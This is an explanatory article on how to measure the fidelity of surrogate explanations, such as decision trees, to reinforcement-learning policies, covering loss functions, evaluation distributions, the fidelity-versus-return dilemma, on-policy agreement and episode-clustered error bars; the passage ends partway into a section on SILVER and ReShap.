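# How to measure the fidelity of an explanation to a policy, and which states to measure it on

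## What does it mean for an explanation to be faithful to a policy?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, a policy is the rule that picks the program's next action. Most modern policies are neural networks, and nobody can tell from a network's parameters why it chooses a particular action. Researchers therefore often train a simpler model, such as a small decision tree, to imitate the network, and use the simpler model as the explanation. This explanation is only as good as the imitation. Researchers call the quality of the imitation fidelity and usually report it as a single percentage. That percentage depends on which situations they compare the two models in, how much weight they give each situation, and how they score a disagreement.

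### States, actions and returns

A standard teaching problem supplies the vocabulary. A cart runs along a track with a pole hinged to its top, and a controller has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart. Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, used a version in which the state, meaning what the controller observes at one moment, consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The action is a push between −3 and 3. Every time step on which the pole stays within about 12 degrees of vertical earns a reward of 1. An episode is one run from start to finish, here at most 1,000 steps, and the return is the total reward collected over the episode, so a perfect controller has a return of 1,000. (Many papers shrink later rewards by a discount factor before adding them up.)

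The policy π maps each state s to an action or to a probability for each available action. Its Q-value, written Q_π(s, a) in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π from then on. If pushing left now keeps the pole up for another 900 steps on average, and pushing right for another 40, their Q-values are 900 and 40.

Actions also determine which states come next. A good controller spends nearly all its time with the pole close to vertical, while a poor one reaches many states where the pole leans steeply. The state distribution d_π describes how often each state occurs when π chooses the actions.

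### How a decision tree learns from a policy's actions

The simpler model is the surrogate, π̂. Bewley (2020) notes in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* that decision trees are a popular choice. To fit one, a researcher runs the policy for many episodes and records each state and the action the policy took there. A fitting algorithm, most often CART (classification and regression trees), then searches the features and thresholds for the yes-or-no question that best sorts the recorded actions, such as "is the pole's angle above 0.02?". The answer splits the records into two groups, and the algorithm repeats the search within each group until the tree reaches a depth limit or the group is too small or too uniform to split. Each end point, or leaf, outputs the most common action among its records, or the average action if actions are numbers.

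Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, fitted decision trees to the policies of teams of simulated drones. They took 100,000 state-action pairs from 1,000 episodes and fitted one tree per drone, aiming to minimise the number of pairs on which the tree's action differs from the recorded one. (CART chooses questions greedily, one at a time, so it may miss the best tree of a given depth.) On 20,000 unseen pairs, the trees matched the networks 97.9% of the time. Trees that saw only the raw observations, 14 numbers per drone, reached 78.2%, and 50 hand-designed features accounted for the rest of the gain. At depth 15, each tree contained about 1,800 questions. An auditor can trace any single decision through at most 15 of them, but hardly anyone could take in the whole tree.

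### The general formula

Bewley writes fidelity as one minus an expected loss, a definition that goes back to work from the 1990s and 2000s on extracting rules from neural networks. With a weight for each state added, the general form is

F = 1 − E[w(s) ℓ(π̂(s), π(s))] / E[w(s)], with s drawn from μ.

Here μ is the evaluation distribution, the distribution of states on which the explanation and the policy are compared. The loss ℓ measures their disagreement in a single state and is 0 when they agree perfectly. The weight w(s) is a non-negative number that makes some states count more than others. Dividing by the average weight makes the result a weighted average, so doubling every weight does not change the result. In practice μ is a finite sample, and both expectations become sums over that sample.

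The drone result is the simplest case. Its μ is the set of held-out recordings, every weight is 1, and the loss is 1 for a wrong action and 0 for a right one. The average loss is 0.021 and F is 0.979. Comparisons of this kind are also common outside reinforcement learning. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists 34 references for them under the name "output faithfulness".

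None of the three choices follows from the surrogate or the policy, so a fidelity figure is incomplete without them. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) makes the dependence on μ explicit by defining fidelity as agreement "under a specified evaluation distribution", which may differ from the distribution used to fit the surrogate. One of Burger's experiments used 50 simple surrogates, each meant to explain a neural network's classifications around one chosen input. With the same surrogates and loss, the average squared difference between the surrogates' probabilities and the network's was 0.0536 over the full neighbourhood of the inputs and 0.1094, about twice as large, close to the inputs.

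### Weighting states and changing the distribution

The formula has one redundancy. Write μ(s) for the probability of state s and ℓ(s) for the loss there. The weighted average loss is then

Σ μ(s) w(s) ℓ(s) / Σ μ(s) w(s) = Σ ν(s) ℓ(s), where ν(s) = μ(s) w(s) / Σ μ(s′) w(s′).

Each ν(s) is non-negative and they sum to 1, so ν is a distribution, proportional to w(s)μ(s). Drawing states from μ and weighting them by w therefore gives the same fidelity as drawing them from ν and weighting them equally. For continuous states, integrals replace the sums.

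Suppose the pole is near vertical in 90% of the sampled states and leaning in the other 10%, and the surrogate always agrees with the policy near vertical but never when the pole leans. Unweighted fidelity is 0.90. If each leaning state gets a weight of 9, the two groups have equal total weight (0.9 × 1 and 0.1 × 9) and fidelity falls to 0.50, as it would if the pole leaned in half of the sampled states. Some familiar practices are weightings of this sort. *Unifying VXAI* mentions researchers who compute fidelity separately for each class when a dataset is unbalanced. If the classes are the policy's actions, averaging the per-class figures weights each state by the inverse of how often the policy takes that state's action across the sample.

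The trick also works in reverse. To score a surrogate over a target distribution ν using states from μ, we can weight each state by w(s) = ν(s)/μ(s), called the importance weight. This ratio exists only where μ(s) is above zero. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) states the condition that the source distribution must have nonzero probability wherever the target distribution does. If no recording contains a pole that is about to fall, no weight can bring that state into the average. Rare states cause a milder version of this problem. A state that makes up one in a thousand of 20,000 samples appears about 20 times. If the weighting gives it half the total weight, half of the fidelity score depends on about 20 comparisons.

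States missing from a sample have to be collected. Al-Tamari and Kadour added random noise to the policy's pushes while recording, which drove the pole into near-failures that a smooth run would never have contained, and recorded how the policy recovered. Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, both rebalanced the visited states and added new ones when they gathered data for fitting a surrogate. Trajectories visit some regions far more often than others, so the team grouped the visited states into clusters and drew evenly from the clusters, an effect that weights could have approximated. They then added noise to the cluster centres and queried the policy at the resulting points, which weights could not have replaced because the policy had never visited many of those points. Both teams changed the data for fitting, but the same reasoning applies to a sample for evaluation.

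### How to score one disagreement

The simplest loss is action mismatch, which is 0 if the surrogate and the policy choose the same action and 1 if they do not. One minus the average loss over states is the percentage agreement that most papers report. For models that output probabilities, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) call this quantity "average top-1 agreement" in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, because only the most likely choice counts. *ReShap* (2026) uses it to compare decision trees, linear regression and logistic regression as surrogates for game-playing policies. Even a perfect score can mean little. In two of the games, MsPacman and RoadRunner, the recorded play of one of the policies contained only a single action. The logistic-regression result is missing there because the regression needs at least two actions to tell apart, but a surrogate that always chose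 that one action would agree with the recordings 100% of the time.

Mismatch is a poor measure when actions are continuous. If the policy pushes with 1.20, a surrogate that pushes with 1.21 counts as just as wrong as one that pushes with −3. Squared error is the usual replacement. If the policy's push is 1.2 and the surrogate's is 0.9, the loss is 0.3² = 0.09, and doubling the gap to 0.6 quadruples the loss to 0.36. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues measure closeness between actions this way, and so do Al-Tamari and Kadour. Al-Tamari and Kadour's study also shows why the loss rarely reaches zero for an ordinary tree. Each leaf outputs one fixed push, so a tree of depth 7, the depth they used, can approximate a continuous range of pushes with at most 128 values. ORCAID reduces this limitation by fitting a small linear formula inside each leaf.

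Squared error has units, which makes "one minus the loss" hard to interpret. If pushes range from −3 to 3, the loss can be as large as 36 and fidelity as low as −35. Researchers therefore divide the loss before subtracting it from one, and the fidelity score depends on what they divide by. If the squared error is 0.09 in every state, dividing by the largest possible loss gives a fidelity of 0.9975. Dividing by the variance of the policy's pushes gives the R² statistic, which is 0.82 if that variance is 0.5. R² is harsher and usually more informative, because it compares the surrogate with a constant guess at the policy's average push.

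When the policy outputs probabilities, a divergence can compare the whole distribution. The most common is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π ‖ π̂) = Σ π(a|s) log[π(a|s) / π̂(a|s)],

with the sum running over actions. If the policy pushes left with probability 0.8 and the surrogate gives 0.6, the loss is 0.8 log(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.4), or about 0.092 with natural logarithms. Swapping the two models gives about 0.105, so a report has to state the direction. The KL divergence is also infinite whenever the surrogate gives zero probability to an action that the policy sometimes takes, and a tree leaf whose records all show the same action does exactly that. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with the average of the two. It is symmetric, never exceeds log 2, and comes to about 0.024 in this example. A simpler option for two actions is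 the squared difference in probability, here 0.2² = 0.04.

These losses can rank surrogates differently, most easily in states where the policy gives two actions nearly equal probability. Suppose in some state the policy pushes left with probability 0.51 and right with probability 0.49.

| | Probability of left | Action mismatch | KL divergence from the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 0.51 | – | – |
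| Surrogate A | 0.99 | 0 | 1.57 |
| Surrogate B | 0.49 | 1 | 0.0008 |

By mismatch, A is perfect and B is wrong. By divergence, B is almost perfect and A is far off. The sensible choice depends on how the policy runs. If it always takes its likeliest action, A predicts the behaviour in this state and B does not. If it draws its action at random from the probabilities, an observer will see it push right about half the time, and A's near-certainty about left is simply misleading. (A loss that counts forfeited return would add a further consideration, since a slip between two equally good actions costs nothing.)

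Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RL Starts before RL*, report a reversal of this kind in language models, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. They used two methods to train copies of a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The copy trained on the larger model's finished answers agreed with the larger model's most likely token 94.25% of the time, against 93.82% for the copy trained on its full token probabilities. But the second copy had the lower, and therefore better, Jensen–Shannon divergence, at 0.01468 against 0.01720. A pair of models that also handle images showed the same reversal. This evidence is a little less clean than the table above, because the researchers tested each copy on text that copy had written. Both scores for a given copy come from the same kind of text, but differences between the copies may reflect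 the states they were tested on as well as how well they imitate the larger model.

### A different test with the same name

Much of the literature on explaining reinforcement learning uses "fidelity" in a different sense, for explanations that contain no surrogate and instead mark the input features, or the moments in an episode, that mattered most. To test such an explanation, researchers remove whatever it marks as critical and measure how far the agent's performance drops, as *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes. A bigger drop counts as higher fidelity. Researchers also remove the parts marked as unimportant, expecting little change.

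*RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for the fidelity of an explanation that assigns each time step of an episode an importance score. The test finds the window of l consecutive steps with the highest average importance in an episode of L steps, replaces the policy's actions in that window with random ones, and lets the policy finish the episode. The fidelity score is log(d/d_max) − log(l/L), where d is the average change in reward and d_max is the largest possible change. If the window is 10 steps of a 100-step episode and the reward changes by 40% of the maximum, the score is log 0.4 − log 0.1, or about 1.39. A change of 10% of the maximum would score 0, because the window is also 10% of the episode. These scores are not on the same scale as a figure such as 97.9%. A list of important steps does not predict actions, so ℓ cannot be applied to it.

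A surrogate can also score highly on agreement while relying on inputs the policy ignores. Suppose that in every recorded state the pole leans in the direction the cart is moving, and that the network responds only to the lean. A tree that splits on the cart's velocity could match every recorded action. But masking the velocity would leave the network's behaviour unchanged, so the tree would fail the removal test.

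Even removal-based definitions of fidelity vary, and they are not always internally consistent. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) replaces the top k features of an input x with their average values and scores the result as 1 − |f(x) − f(x with those features masked)| / (|f(x)| + ε), where f is the model's output and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The paper treats a score near 1 as a sign that the masked features matter, but the formula gives a score near 1 when masking them barely changes the output.

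## Is the surrogate meant to explain the policy or to replace it?

A tree that predicts the policy's push in every state can also control the cart. Researchers can therefore run a surrogate as a controller and measure its return, which many papers report alongside fidelity. Fidelity matters if people will keep running the policy and use the tree to understand it, while return matters if the tree will replace the policy. Papers often leave the intended use unclear. Al-Tamari and Kadour, for instance, have "explainable reinforcement learning" in their title but write that their primary goal was a tree that could replace the network without a loss in control quality.

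### Zhou's fidelity-accuracy dilemma

The confusion is older than deep reinforcement learning. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, found it in research on turning neural-network classifiers into readable if-then rules. Researchers in that field judged rules on four criteria:

- fidelity, here the rules' percentage agreement with the network
- accuracy, the percentage of test examples on which the rules give the correct class
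- consistency, whether rules from different training runs classify examples in the same way
- comprehensibility, measured by the number of rules and of conditions per rule

Zhou had recently worked on an algorithm with two useful settings. One produced rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy, and the other did the reverse. The four criteria gave no reason to prefer either.

Write h(x) for the correct class of an example x, f_N(x) for the network's answer and f_R(x) for the rules' answer. Over a test set X,

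fidelity = 1 − Prob[f_R(x) ≠ f_N(x)]

accuracy = 1 − Prob[f_R(x) ≠ h(x)].

Now suppose we add one test example t that the network gets wrong, and we can revise the rules to handle it. No revision for t improves both scores, because copying the network's answer lowers accuracy and giving the correct answer lowers fidelity. With more than two classes, the rules could also give a third answer, which lowers both.

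If the network errs on a share e of the test set, fidelity and accuracy therefore cannot add up to more than 2 − e. For a network that is 90% accurate, rules with perfect fidelity are also 90% accurate, and perfectly accurate rules have a fidelity of 90%. Zhou points out that several teams had extracted rules that generalised better than the original network. Raising the fidelity of those rules to 100% would have lowered their accuracy to the network's.

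In classification, a surrogate's fidelity also limits how far its accuracy can differ from the original model's, because only examples where the two models disagree can contribute to the difference. Rules with 98% fidelity to a 90%-accurate network must be between 88% and 92% accurate.

Zhou chooses between fidelity and accuracy by asking what the rules are for. If the goal is an accurate and readable classifier, the network is only a tool for building it, and copying the network's mistakes has no value. Zhou calls this rule extraction *using* neural networks and drops fidelity from the criteria. If the goal is to understand the network, the rules have to reproduce its mistakes too. Zhou calls this rule extraction *for* neural networks and drops accuracy. Rules more accurate than the network are unwelcome here because they cannot show how the network works. For example, if a lender's network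 wrongly rejects everyone from one postcode, a good explanation includes that rule.

*A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) applies this distinction to models that combine many decision trees. It places existing work on these models in the group that researchers judge mainly by accuracy on new data.

### A faithful surrogate that predicts badly

*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) compares three models that predict medical insurance costs: a linear regression, a small neural network, and a linear surrogate trained to imitate the network. The surrogate had high fidelity, with an R² of 0.92 against the network's predictions. The network's R² against the actual costs was 0.87, the linear regression's was 0.78, and the surrogate's was 0.67. Someone who wanted a simple formula for these costs would therefore have done better to fit a line to the data than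 to the network's predictions.

Eshbaugh attributes the network's advantage to the part of its function that a linear surrogate cannot capture. That explains the gap between the surrogate and the network, but not the gap between the surrogate and the plain regression, which is also linear. The second gap probably arises because the surrogate copied a systematic error of the network. If the network's errors had no linear relationship to the inputs, least squares would give the same line whether we fitted it to the network's predictions or to the data. Copying the network's errors is desirable in a surrogate meant to explain the network, but not in one meant to replace it.

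In a second experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network on Californian housing data from only the middle 80% of the income range. The surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 both in that range and in the top tenth of incomes. Its typical prediction error was 0.199 larger than the network's in the middle range but 0.086 smaller in the top tenth. The network's own error rose from 0.519 in the middle range to 0.927 in the top tenth, an increase that a fidelity score cannot measure.

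### Why the problem is worse for agents

Bewley extends Zhou's argument to policies. Accuracy has no direct equivalent for a policy, because the environment supplies only rewards, not labels that mark each push of the cart as correct or incorrect. The nearest counterpart is the surrogate's expected return when it chooses the actions.

Return is a much weaker measure than accuracy of how closely a surrogate matches the policy's behaviour. Suppose a policy always drops the pole when the cart nears the left end of the track. A surrogate tree that keeps the pole up in those states will have a higher return than the policy, but it won't show the flaw that an explanation should reveal.

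Equal returns do not imply similar behaviour either. In Al-Tamari and Kadour's test, the tree kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in 50 consecutive episodes, the highest possible return. But the network balanced the pole with fine adjustments, while the tree switched rapidly between a few fixed pushes. An engineer who studied only the tree would wrongly expect the policy to jerk the cart back and forth. The return does not reflect this difference because the reward depends only on whether the pole is up.

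In classification, a surrogate that disagrees with the model on 2% of inputs can lose at most 2 percentage points of accuracy. No such bound holds for the return of a policy. A surrogate that disagrees with the policy in 2% of states can lose far more than 2% of the return, because one bad action may end the episode and smaller errors lead the surrogate into states the policy rarely visits.

Fidelity itself also splits into several measures once the data come from an agent. Bewley lists these candidates, and says the list is almost certainly incomplete:

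- on-policy fidelity, over the states the policy visits
- surrogate-state fidelity, over the states the surrogate visits when in charge
- fidelity over states chosen as interesting, for example because they strongly affect the return
- the surrogate's expected return
- the absolute difference between the surrogate's expected return and the policy's
- the difference between the two models' occupancy measures, meaning how often each state-action pair occurs when each model is in charge
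- consistency and comprehensibility, as in Zhou's criteria

A surrogate that matched the policy's occupancy measure perfectly would be identical to the policy, because only one policy produces any given occupancy measure. It would also score perfectly on every other measure of fidelity. But a small tree will rarely match it perfectly, and an imperfect surrogate can improve on one measure without improving on the others.

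Bewley therefore asks researchers to commit to one of two projects. Those building a replacement should use the policy as a stepping stone, care about return, and feel free to throw the policy away at the end. Those explaining a policy should treat the surrogate as a "scientific instrument" and choose some form of fidelity, with on-policy fidelity as the default. Bewley compares running such a surrogate as a controller to fielding a piece of sports-analytics software in a soccer match. (Bewley has a related objection to researchers who prove that a surrogate is safe and then credit the policy with the result.)

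### Do agreement and return come apart in practice?

Bewley complains that researchers often train a surrogate for one measure and then judge it on another. One of Bewley's examples is Coppens, Efthymiadis and colleagues (2019), who trained soft decision trees to imitate a network that plays a Mario game. Each branching point in a soft decision tree is a learned filter over the inputs. Bewley reports that the trees' reward levelled off at about 30% below the network's as they grew, and that going from depth 6 to depth 7 doubled the tree's size without increasing its reward. Bewley takes this as a clear illustration that fidelity and return differ, but gives no fidelity figure for either depth. That makes the evidence weaker than Bewley suggests, because we would expect the reward to stay flat if the deeper tree was no more faithful.

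The other main example is *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning*, in which Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2020) simulated traffic with 11 vehicles on five track layouts. Each vehicle chose among five levels of acceleration. They used two hand-written controllers in place of learned policies. One was a decision tree with 39 leaves, so a tree could in principle copy it exactly. The other contained a feedback formula that no finite tree can match, which capped accuracy at around 97.5%. They grew a large tree for each controller and then pruned it in stages.

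In Bewley's summary, the largest trees agreed with the controller on more than 99.9% of unseen data, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. The 99.9% figure can only refer to the first controller. A possible reason, given in the original paper, is that a tree with fewer leaves changes its acceleration less often and so drives more smoothly. The effect may be real, but for the first controller, all but the most heavily pruned trees averaged only one or two failures (a collision or a traffic standstill) in 100 episodes, so "twice as good" could mean one failure instead of two. Across all the trees, the more accurate ones generally had fewer failures.

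Later studies give better evidence. Qian and Zhao (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, fitted surrogates to networks that play Atari games. A logistic regression that agreed with its network in 82.9% of states played MsPacman badly, while a decision tree that agreed in only 54.7% of states scored slightly higher at RoadRunner than the network it imitated. But those surrogates imitated different networks in different games. Three studies allow a cleaner comparison, between surrogates of the same policy or at least of policies for the same task. *ReShap* includes a game in which the player lands a spacecraft. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested several kinds of surrogate on simulated robots, including the one-legged Hopper. Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*,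 used battles between two teams of eight marines in the strategy game StarCraft II.

| Study and task | More faithful surrogate | Less faithful surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| *ReShap*, lunar lander | Decision tree: 78.0% agreement, 45.6% of the policy's return | Logistic regression: 73.0% agreement, 198.4% of the return |
| Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, Hopper | Decision tree: squared error 0.056, 17% of the return | RuleFit (a linear model with rules as inputs): squared error 0.077, 85% of the return |
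| Liu and colleagues, eight marines | Decision tree: 79.1% agreement, wins 24.0% of battles | Support vector machine: 76.9% agreement, wins 78.8% of battles |

In each row, the surrogate that imitates the policy better performs far worse. The 198.4% probably overstates the difference, because the policy was one of the study's weaker ones and dividing by its small return inflates every ratio. (Linear regression scored −1,471% for the same policy.) The Hopper figures are averages over nine runs, with standard errors of about three percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference there.

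Surrogates with nearly equal fidelity can perform very differently when they replace the policy. In a task where a cart balances two linked poles, two of Lopez-Miguel and colleagues' surrogates had the same squared error, 0.012, but one earned 103% of the policy's return and the other 69%. In the marine battles, a tree from the established extraction method VIPER agreed with the policy 76.5% of the time and won 0.7% of battles, while the support vector machine agreed 76.9% of the time and won 78.8%.

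*ReShap* responds by making return the primary measure and fidelity a secondary one. That is reasonable for choosing a replacement, but it is backwards for choosing an explanation, because the logistic regression that earns twice the policy's return must be doing something in the game that the policy does not.

### Is there a coherent compromise?

Bewley claims, following Zhou, that there is "no coherent halfway point" between the two goals. Liu and colleagues' method, FIPE, is a direct attempt to find one. They argue that existing extraction methods chase reward and so produce explanations that contradict the policy. In one StarCraft II task, they report, VIPER's explanations matched the policy's decisions only about 40% of the time. FIPE adds a penalty for disagreement to the return that guides the extraction:

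R = U − η (π(a|s) − π̂(a|s))²

Here U is the discounted return, and η sets the penalty for disagreement. Liu and colleagues also score the finished surrogates by the average of normalised reward and agreement.

With three marines on each side, agreement with the policy and win rate improved together. FIPE's tree agreed with the policy 89.3% of the time and won 87.7% of battles, while trees from two older methods agreed 71.7% and 66.0% of the time and won about 77%. This is consistent with Zhou, because the dilemma arises only where copying the policy and doing well require different actions, and a poor surrogate has many states where a single correction improves both.

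The battles with eight marines show the problem with averaging. Across five surrogates, agreement ranged only from 76.5% to 79.1%, while win rates ranged from 0.7% to 78.8%. Ranking the surrogates by the composite score would therefore mostly rank them by reward, and would put the support vector machine above the tree that describes the policy slightly better. Whether users want an explanation or a replacement, one of the two original numbers would serve them better.

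Lopez-Miguel and colleagues report squared error and the share of return separately, so readers can use whichever they need. But their procedure for building ORCAID surrogates mixes the goals of explaining the policy and replacing it. It repeatedly collects states where the surrogate and the policy disagree strongly, adds them to the training data with the policy's actions, and refits the surrogate. If the refitted surrogate earns less reward than the previous one, the procedure discards it and stops, even if it imitates the policy better. This rule makes sense for a replacement, and the team does suggest deploying such models in place of the original policies, but the stopping rule for an explanation should depend on fidelity.

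The same team also used return in a way that fits Bewley's distinction well. Many control tasks are symmetric, so a rule that works when a robot bends one way should often work when it bends the other way. The team takes a rule from the surrogate, mirrors the condition under which it applies, and runs the original policy with the mirrored rule overriding it wherever the mirrored condition holds. If the return rises significantly, the policy was choosing badly in those states. In the lunar-lander task, mirroring one rule along one axis at a time exposed a weakness in eight of nine runs, and the largest improvement was 5.8%. In other tasks, very crude surrogates that only divide the state space in two were often enough. A higher return therefore proves that the policy has a flaw, but it isn't evidence that the surrogate has high fidelity, because the surrogate is used only to choose where to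 look.

Bewley's claim works well as an objection to weighted averages, which let a gain in return offset a loss of fidelity even when nobody has said who would want that trade. But it is too strong as a general rule. Suppose a company wants to replace a drone controller with a readable one, and its operators have spent years learning how the old controller behaves. The company needs good performance but also has a reason to want familiar behaviour, so it could set a minimum return and choose the most faithful surrogate that meets it. Zhou's test case still applies, because the company has to decide for each of the old controller's mistakes whether to keep it for the sake of familiarity.

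## What does agreement over the policy's own states tell you?

Bewley's default for explaining a policy is on-policy fidelity, which is agreement over the states that the policy itself visits. In the general formula, μ becomes d_π and every weight is 1. The policy chooses every action, and the surrogate only predicts what the policy will do next.

Agreement over the policy's own states describes behaviour that occurs in deployment, because a deployed policy generates its own states. Computing it requires only a log of states and actions, so a team can score an explanation of a robot that it cannot simulate and would not risk letting the surrogate control. The evaluation is also an ordinary supervised-learning problem, with training and test data from the same distribution, so the usual methods for test sets and error bars apply with small changes.

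The distribution d_π depends on where episodes start and how actions are selected, as well as on the policy. A drone that always takes off from one corner visits different states from the same drone starting at random positions, and a policy that samples its actions visits different states from one that always takes its most likely action. Test recordings should match deployment in these respects. The noise that Al-Tamari and Kadour added to the policy's pushes is useful when fitting a tree, but it would make a test sample less representative of normal operation.

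### Estimating the score from recorded episodes

To estimate the score, we run the policy for a few hundred episodes, hold out some whole episodes before fitting the surrogate, and compare the two models' actions in every state of the held-out episodes. We must compare their actions in the same state. Bewley criticises a study of a car-following controller that compared the two models' actions at the same moment. Once the models have chosen different actions, they are in different states, so a later difference in their actions may not be a disagreement. Al-Tamari and Kadour avoided this problem by giving both models the same recorded states.

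Splitting the data by whole episodes matters because the pole barely moves between time steps. If we shuffled individual states into training and test sets, almost every test state would have a nearly identical state in the training set, and a large tree could score well by memorizing. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of data for detecting attacks on industrial control systems, found this mistake in several studies of sensor records. It cites experiments in which random splits produced substantially higher scores than chronological ones.

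*The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) measured the effect on a different task, separating the surface colours in film frames from the lighting. A network scored 17.65 decibels on surface colour when the test frames were chosen at random, 17.28 when they came from later in the same scenes, and 16.16 when they came from new scenes. Testing on later frames removed only about a quarter of the inflation, which suggests that splitting each episode into early and late parts is a poor substitute for holding out whole episodes.

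*LeHami* (2026), a study of models that predict how pendulums swing, splits its data in a way worth copying. It puts each episode in exactly one of the training, validation and test sets, and has every pendulum design contribute equally to each set. If a policy runs continuously, there may be too few separate runs to divide neatly. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) handles a similar problem with number sequences by cutting at most one sequence, and only once, so that neighbouring steps are separated only at that cut.

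Researchers also have to choose between pooling the states from all episodes and averaging the episodes' scores. Suppose the cart-pole policy balances for 1,000 steps in one episode and drops the pole after 50 in another, and the surrogate matches 990 of its actions in the first and 30 in the second. Pooling gives 1,020/1,050, or 97.1%, while averaging 99% and 60% gives 79.5%. Pooling fits the definition above because it estimates agreement at a random moment. Averaging gives extra weight to the states in short episodes, which in this task are the failures.

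### Error bars by episode

Disagreements tend to come in runs, because a surrogate that misreads one state will probably misread the next. A thousand states from one episode therefore carry less information than a thousand states from different episodes. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for the same problem in language-model tests, where several questions can concern one passage of text. For a policy, each episode is a cluster. Let c_ij be 1 if the models agree at step i of episode j and 0 otherwise, and let n be the total number of steps. The standard error is

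SE = (1/n) √[ Σ_j ( Σ_i (c_ij − F) )² ].

The inner sum adds up an episode's deviations before squaring them, so a run of errors counts as one large deviation.

The adjustment can be large. Suppose a surrogate scores 97.9% on 20,000 states from 200 episodes of 100 steps each. If all the states were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.2 percentage points. If every episode were either all agreement or all disagreement, there would be only 200 independent observations, and the margin would be 2.0 points. Real data fall somewhere between. Even a modest correlation of 0.1 between steps of the same episode gives a margin of about 0.7 points.

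Farooq and Iqbal report 97.9% agreement for their drone trees, ±1.2 points. Sampling error from 20,000 independent pairs would be far smaller, so the ±1.2 probably reflects the spread between their five random seeds. If so, it shows how much fidelity varies when the procedure is repeated, not how precisely they measured the fidelity of any one tree. They describe the test pairs as disjoint from the training pairs, but the two sets could still share episodes.

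A bootstrap does the same job without a formula. We draw 200 episodes at random from the 200, allowing repeats, recompute the agreement, and do this a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) resamples whole trajectories of language-model agents this way. *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026), which tests models that predict how a video will continue, resamples its 704 videos instead of the 27,000 trials cut from them. Its 10,000 repetitions took about 35 seconds because they reused stored scores. The method needs a reasonable number of episodes. For subgroups with few videos, the same study kept the simpler trial-level intervals and warned that they show only spread.

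### The question it answers

On-policy fidelity is the probability that the surrogate correctly predicts the policy's next action at a random moment of normal operation.

Agreement over the policy's own states is the right measure for describing routine behaviour or auditing typical decisions. The new operators of a warehouse robot want a few rules that cover what it does on most days, and a rule that fails only in a rare manoeuvre matters little to them. An auditor who draws 500 decisions at random from the drones' logs and traces each through a tree with 97.9% fidelity should expect about ten of the paths to end in an action the policy didn't choose.

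On-policy fidelity has a practical meaning in systems that withhold doubtful explanations. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) bases its written explanations on a decision tree, and generates an explanation only when the tree and the policy choose the same action. If the policy is in control, on-policy fidelity is the share of moments for which a user can get an explanation. This filter removes explanations of the wrong action, but the tree can still choose the policy's action for a different reason than the policy does. The moments without an explanation may well be the unusual ones that users most want explained.

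On-policy fidelity does not predict how well the surrogate would control the agent, because the surrogate's errors can compound once it chooses the actions. In *Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse* (2026), a compressed robot policy matched the original on held-out recordings but failed when it controlled the robot.

### What the average hides

Suppose a self-driving car steers straight 95% of the time. A surrogate that always outputs "straight" has an on-policy fidelity of 95% and explains nothing about when the car turns. We can correct for this by comparing the surrogate with the best constant guess:

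corrected fidelity = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀),

where F₀ is the share of states in which the policy takes its most common action. The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for a surrogate no better than the constant guess, and negative for a worse one. (R² makes the same kind of correction for squared error.)

The correction does not show which actions the surrogate gets wrong. Surrogates A and B below have the same score before and after it.

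| Surrogate | Straight steps predicted correctly | Turns predicted correctly | Fidelity | Corrected fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always straight | 100% | 0% | 95% | 0 |
| A | 100% | 40% | 97% | 0.4 |
| B | 96.8% | 100% | 97% | 0.4 |

Explanation A misses most of the car's turns, while explanation B predicts all of them but also predicts some that never happen. Someone who wants to know why the car turns will learn more from B, so researchers should report the agreement for each action as well as the average.

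Even 97% agreement may be a low score. If each turn lasts 20 time steps, the car changes between turning and going straight only twice in every 400 steps, so a rule that always predicts the previous action would be right 99.5% of the time. That rule is useless as an explanation, but it scores well because the action rarely changes. The hard part is predicting when the action will change, and a team can measure how well an explanation does this by computing agreement separately for the steps where a change occurs.

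A good average can also hide unreliable parts of a tree. Farooq and Iqbal report a mean leaf purity of 0.94 on held-out data, where purity is the probability that a leaf's predicted action is correct. If they had weighted each leaf by the number of states that reach it, we would expect the mean to equal the fidelity, 0.979. The most likely explanation for the gap is that they counted all leaves equally and the rarely used leaves are less accurate. If so, a rule picked from the tree at random would be less faithful, on average, than the tree as a whole.

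### How SILVER and ReShap compute their scores

Li, Siddique and Cao (2025) present an extraction method called SILVER in *From Explainability to Interpretability*. For the cart-pole task, they sampled states from 100 episodes of each policy and calculated how much each feature contributed to the action in each state. They grouped the states by these contributions, found points where the groups meet, and fitted a linear boundary between pushing left and pushing right. In the January 2025 version of the paper, they evaluated the surrogates by return over 10 episodes, where all of them earned the maximum of 500, and reported no fidelity score.

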